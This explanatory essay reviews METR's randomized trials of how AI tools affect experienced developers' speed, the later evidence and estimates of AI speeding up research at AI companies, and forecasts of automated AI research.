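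METR's estimate for Ruby ranged from 40% shorter to 200% longer, meaning a 100-minute task could take anywhere from 60 to 300 minutes with AI. A LessWrong reader accused Ruby of looking for reasons to dismiss a study that had proved Ruby's memory wrong. Ruby replied that the result had made them less confident, but that such a wide range did not show their memory was wrong. One of the study's authors agreed, because the estimates for individual developers were so noisy. The perception gap is a finding about the group, so some developers may have judged their own speed correctly.

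Ruby could accept having been slower with AI in February 2025 but found it much harder to believe that this was still true a few months later, because the models had improved so much. Ruby may well have been right, but this was also an impression of speed, and new measurements would have to confirm it.

Ruby had also kept important tasks out of the trial for fear of having to do them without AI. METR was still dealing with this kind of selection effect in February 2026. It proposed shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that developers would follow the rules more closely. It also planned to study records of how developers use AI in their normal work, including detailed transcripts.

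## What the result implied for forecasts of automated research

METR studied open-source developers partly to learn about AI companies. If models help to build their own successors, AI could improve faster than companies and governments can put safeguards in place, and METR wanted an early measure of whether this had begun. Companies can easily estimate the effect by testing models on benchmarks or asking their staff how much time AI saves, but the trial gave reasons to distrust both methods.

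The dispute over surveys continued into May 2026, when METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic that cited a survey of its staff. METR thought the answers gave little evidence about the level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

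Others used the trial to argue that staff were exaggerating. Anthropic's heaviest AI users had reported a median doubling of their productivity. In a LessWrong thread started by wunan, a commenter refused to believe this because METR had found that people overestimate such gains. The trial is a reason to doubt the figure, but it can't be used to correct it. METR's developers took about one and a half times as long as they believed. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, they would still be about a third faster with AI, and the error may not carry over to different people, tools and work.

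### Benchmarks and the time horizon

The slowdown was harder to reconcile with METR's measurements of what models can do alone. METR tracks a "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model completes about half the time. By early 2025, this horizon had been doubling roughly every seven months. METR considered three explanations for the conflict: the trial might understate what AI can do, benchmarks and anecdotes might overstate it, or each might be roughly accurate for a different kind of work.

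The last of these can be true even if every measurement is correct. Suppose an expert needs 60 minutes for a task that an agent completes in half of its attempts. If prompting the agent and running an automatic test take 10 minutes, trying the agent first takes 40 minutes on average, because the expert still has to do the whole task by hand half the time. But if the expert must also spend 25 minutes reading and checking each attempt, the average rises to 65 minutes, even though the agent's success rate is the same.

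There is also direct evidence that benchmarks overstate useful work. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, a collection of its shorter research updates, examined fixes that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software bugs. All the fixes had passed the benchmark's tests, but project maintainers would not have accepted about half of them. The developers in METR's 2025 study had to meet the maintainers' standard. More human feedback might have made some of the rejected fixes acceptable, though that feedback takes time too.

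### From coding speed to research speed

Even an accurate measure of AI's effect on coding speed does not translate directly into research speed. Suppose coding takes up half of a 100-hour research project, and AI doubles coding speed. The project then needs 25 hours of coding and 50 hours of other work, or 75 in all, so research goes 1.33 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, the project would still need 50 hours, and research would go only twice as fast. If coding took 19% longer, the project would take 109.5 hours.

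This calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. They may instead run more experiments once code takes less time to write, which would raise the benefit, though they may lack the computing power to run them.

Commenters in the main Hacker News thread rarely extended the argument to automated research, and mostly discussed ordinary programming and companies' promises about it. One suspected that the economists and machine-learning experts who had forecast large savings were repeating the claims of companies that sell AI tools, and that executives then believed those claims. Another found the tools useful, but not nearly as life-changing as their company's chief executive wanted staff to think.

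The trial was good evidence against claims that AI had already transformed expert programming by early 2025, but much weaker evidence against forecasts about later years. Three months before it appeared, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They later added that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. Such a scenario depends on how fast AI tools are improving, which a single measurement of early-2025 tools cannot show.

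A better test of the AI 2027 scenario is to check its predictions as they fall due. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July they had raised the estimate to about 75%. AI progress was behind the scenario's schedule, but much closer to it than the 19% slowdown alone might have suggested.

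### "Try this month's models"

Many commenters responded to the trial by pointing to newer tools. One said the familiar complaint about AI, that the last 20% of a job takes most of the time, no longer applied to the latest models. The day before, this person had described a WordPress plugin to a model and received one that worked the first time. Another said they revised all their beliefs about AI coding every week, as promising methods failed and others worked better than expected.

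Sceptics thought the tools' defenders were making excuses, and one could hardly think of another major technology product whose defenders blamed users so much. If critics must always try a newer model, no result can count against the tools, because a careful trial takes months and the models will have changed by the time its results are published.

METR had warned that later models might give a different result, and one of the study's authors told commenters that changes in models and tools were already making the method hard to repeat elsewhere. The 19% figure might therefore have been out of date, but it did not follow that the newest models made developers faster. People who said so in July 2025 were mostly relying on their own impressions, which the trial had just shown can be far from the truth.

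Commenters were still citing the trial in a thread about AI and productivity about three years after ChatGPT's release. One had never heard of it and wrongly thought it had attracted little attention on Hacker News. Another complained that most people who cited the trial had not read as far as METR's table of conclusions that the trial did not support. A third thought the trial should make people somewhat less confident that AI speeds up development, even when developers say it does. That is reasonable, but METR was already collecting newer data by then.

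### METR's second experiment

METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories, and METR again decided at random whether to allow AI on each task. The new recruits worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR published the raw results in February 2026.

| Developers | Average time when AI is allowed | Confidence interval |
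|---|---|---|
| The original 16, February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the original 16, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

For the returning developers, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 82 minutes with it, compared with 119 for the original group. If coding is half of a research project, that saving would make the research about 1.1 times as fast. But the confidence intervals for both the returning developers and the new recruits include zero effect. The returning developers had also gained months of practice, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better models. The recruits' smaller saving is a little surprising, since many people expected AI to help more on small, new projects, but the intervals overlap too much for a firm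 comparison.

METR called its new data an unreliable signal and thought the true time savings were probably larger, mainly because of a selection effect. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. One developer from the original trial felt torn between helping to update the result and enjoying using AI. A new participant compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

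Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time on four of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves 20% of the total time, but if the developer withholds those four tasks, the experiment finds no saving.

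METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks, which could also make AI look less useful than it is. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken, since they worked on something else while they waited.

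These problems mostly suggest a larger saving, but not how large. Developers withheld tasks because they expected AI to help, and METR's first trial had shown that such expectations can be wrong. A later reanalysis of the released data offers some evidence that the developers were partly right. AI cut task times by about 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast savings of at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. The developer who gained most had an estimated saving of 25%.

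The reanalysis then assumed that half of the relevant tasks and developers were missing, and that AI helped them about as much as in the most favourable cases in the data. This gave an overall saving of 20%. The figure is only an illustration, because nobody observed the missing tasks and the one-hour cutoff was chosen partly because it gave a larger difference. Still, it shows how a moderate real saving could appear small in METR's data.

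METR considered giving developers fixed tasks, so that they couldn't withhold the ones that suit AI. It also considered assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would make developers less selective about which tasks they submit, but even more people might refuse to join, and comparing different people gives a less precise result.

### Measuring the AI companies themselves

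Records from AI companies avoid the need to persuade people to work without AI, but they have no comparison group. In July 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa tried to estimate AI's effect on productivity from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. According to the summary in METR's *Notes*, standard economic assumptions imply that coding agents alone had made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

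Kwa's simplest model gives coding and all other work equal weight:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. This is more than the twofold limit in the earlier example because researchers can now substitute some coding for other work, for instance by testing more ideas instead of thinking longer about each. If coding and other work had to stay in fixed proportions, researchers who had spent half their time coding could at most double their useful code.

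The weak point in Kwa's estimate is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before. In the 2025 trial, developers who completed tasks both with AI allowed and with it disallowed added about 1.8 times as many lines when it was allowed, though this figure was very imprecise. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by 1.8 reduces the gain in research output from 2.83 to about 2.1. Nate Rush, commenting on a draft, thought that much of the extra code might have very little value. He suggested that the real increase could be closer to 2.5 times, which would make researchers only about 1.6 times as productive. Kwa's estimate also concerned people's work, not the overall pace of AI progress, which depends on computing power as well.

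METR then measured that pace more directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal records and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

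This approach does not depend on whether staff feel faster, and it captures delays outside coding. It cannot separate AI's contribution from other causes as a randomized trial can, so the 80% is a judgement. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The finding is still a striking one from the organization that had measured a slowdown in 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.)

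Other companies also credited AI with speeding up their research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI reported that researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but warned that overall progress probably would not keep pace with those measures. It published a sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, but failed 75% of complex tasks involving the code that runs models. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

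METR's new assessment was the biggest single source of evidence for the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had chosen the speedup of programmers at AI companies as their favourite basis for predicting when AI would automate coding. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, a speedup reached five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Unless companies deliberately slow down, they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Extrapolating from the speedups that staff report gives a later date, mid-2028, and the forecasters caution that even those reports may be too optimistic.
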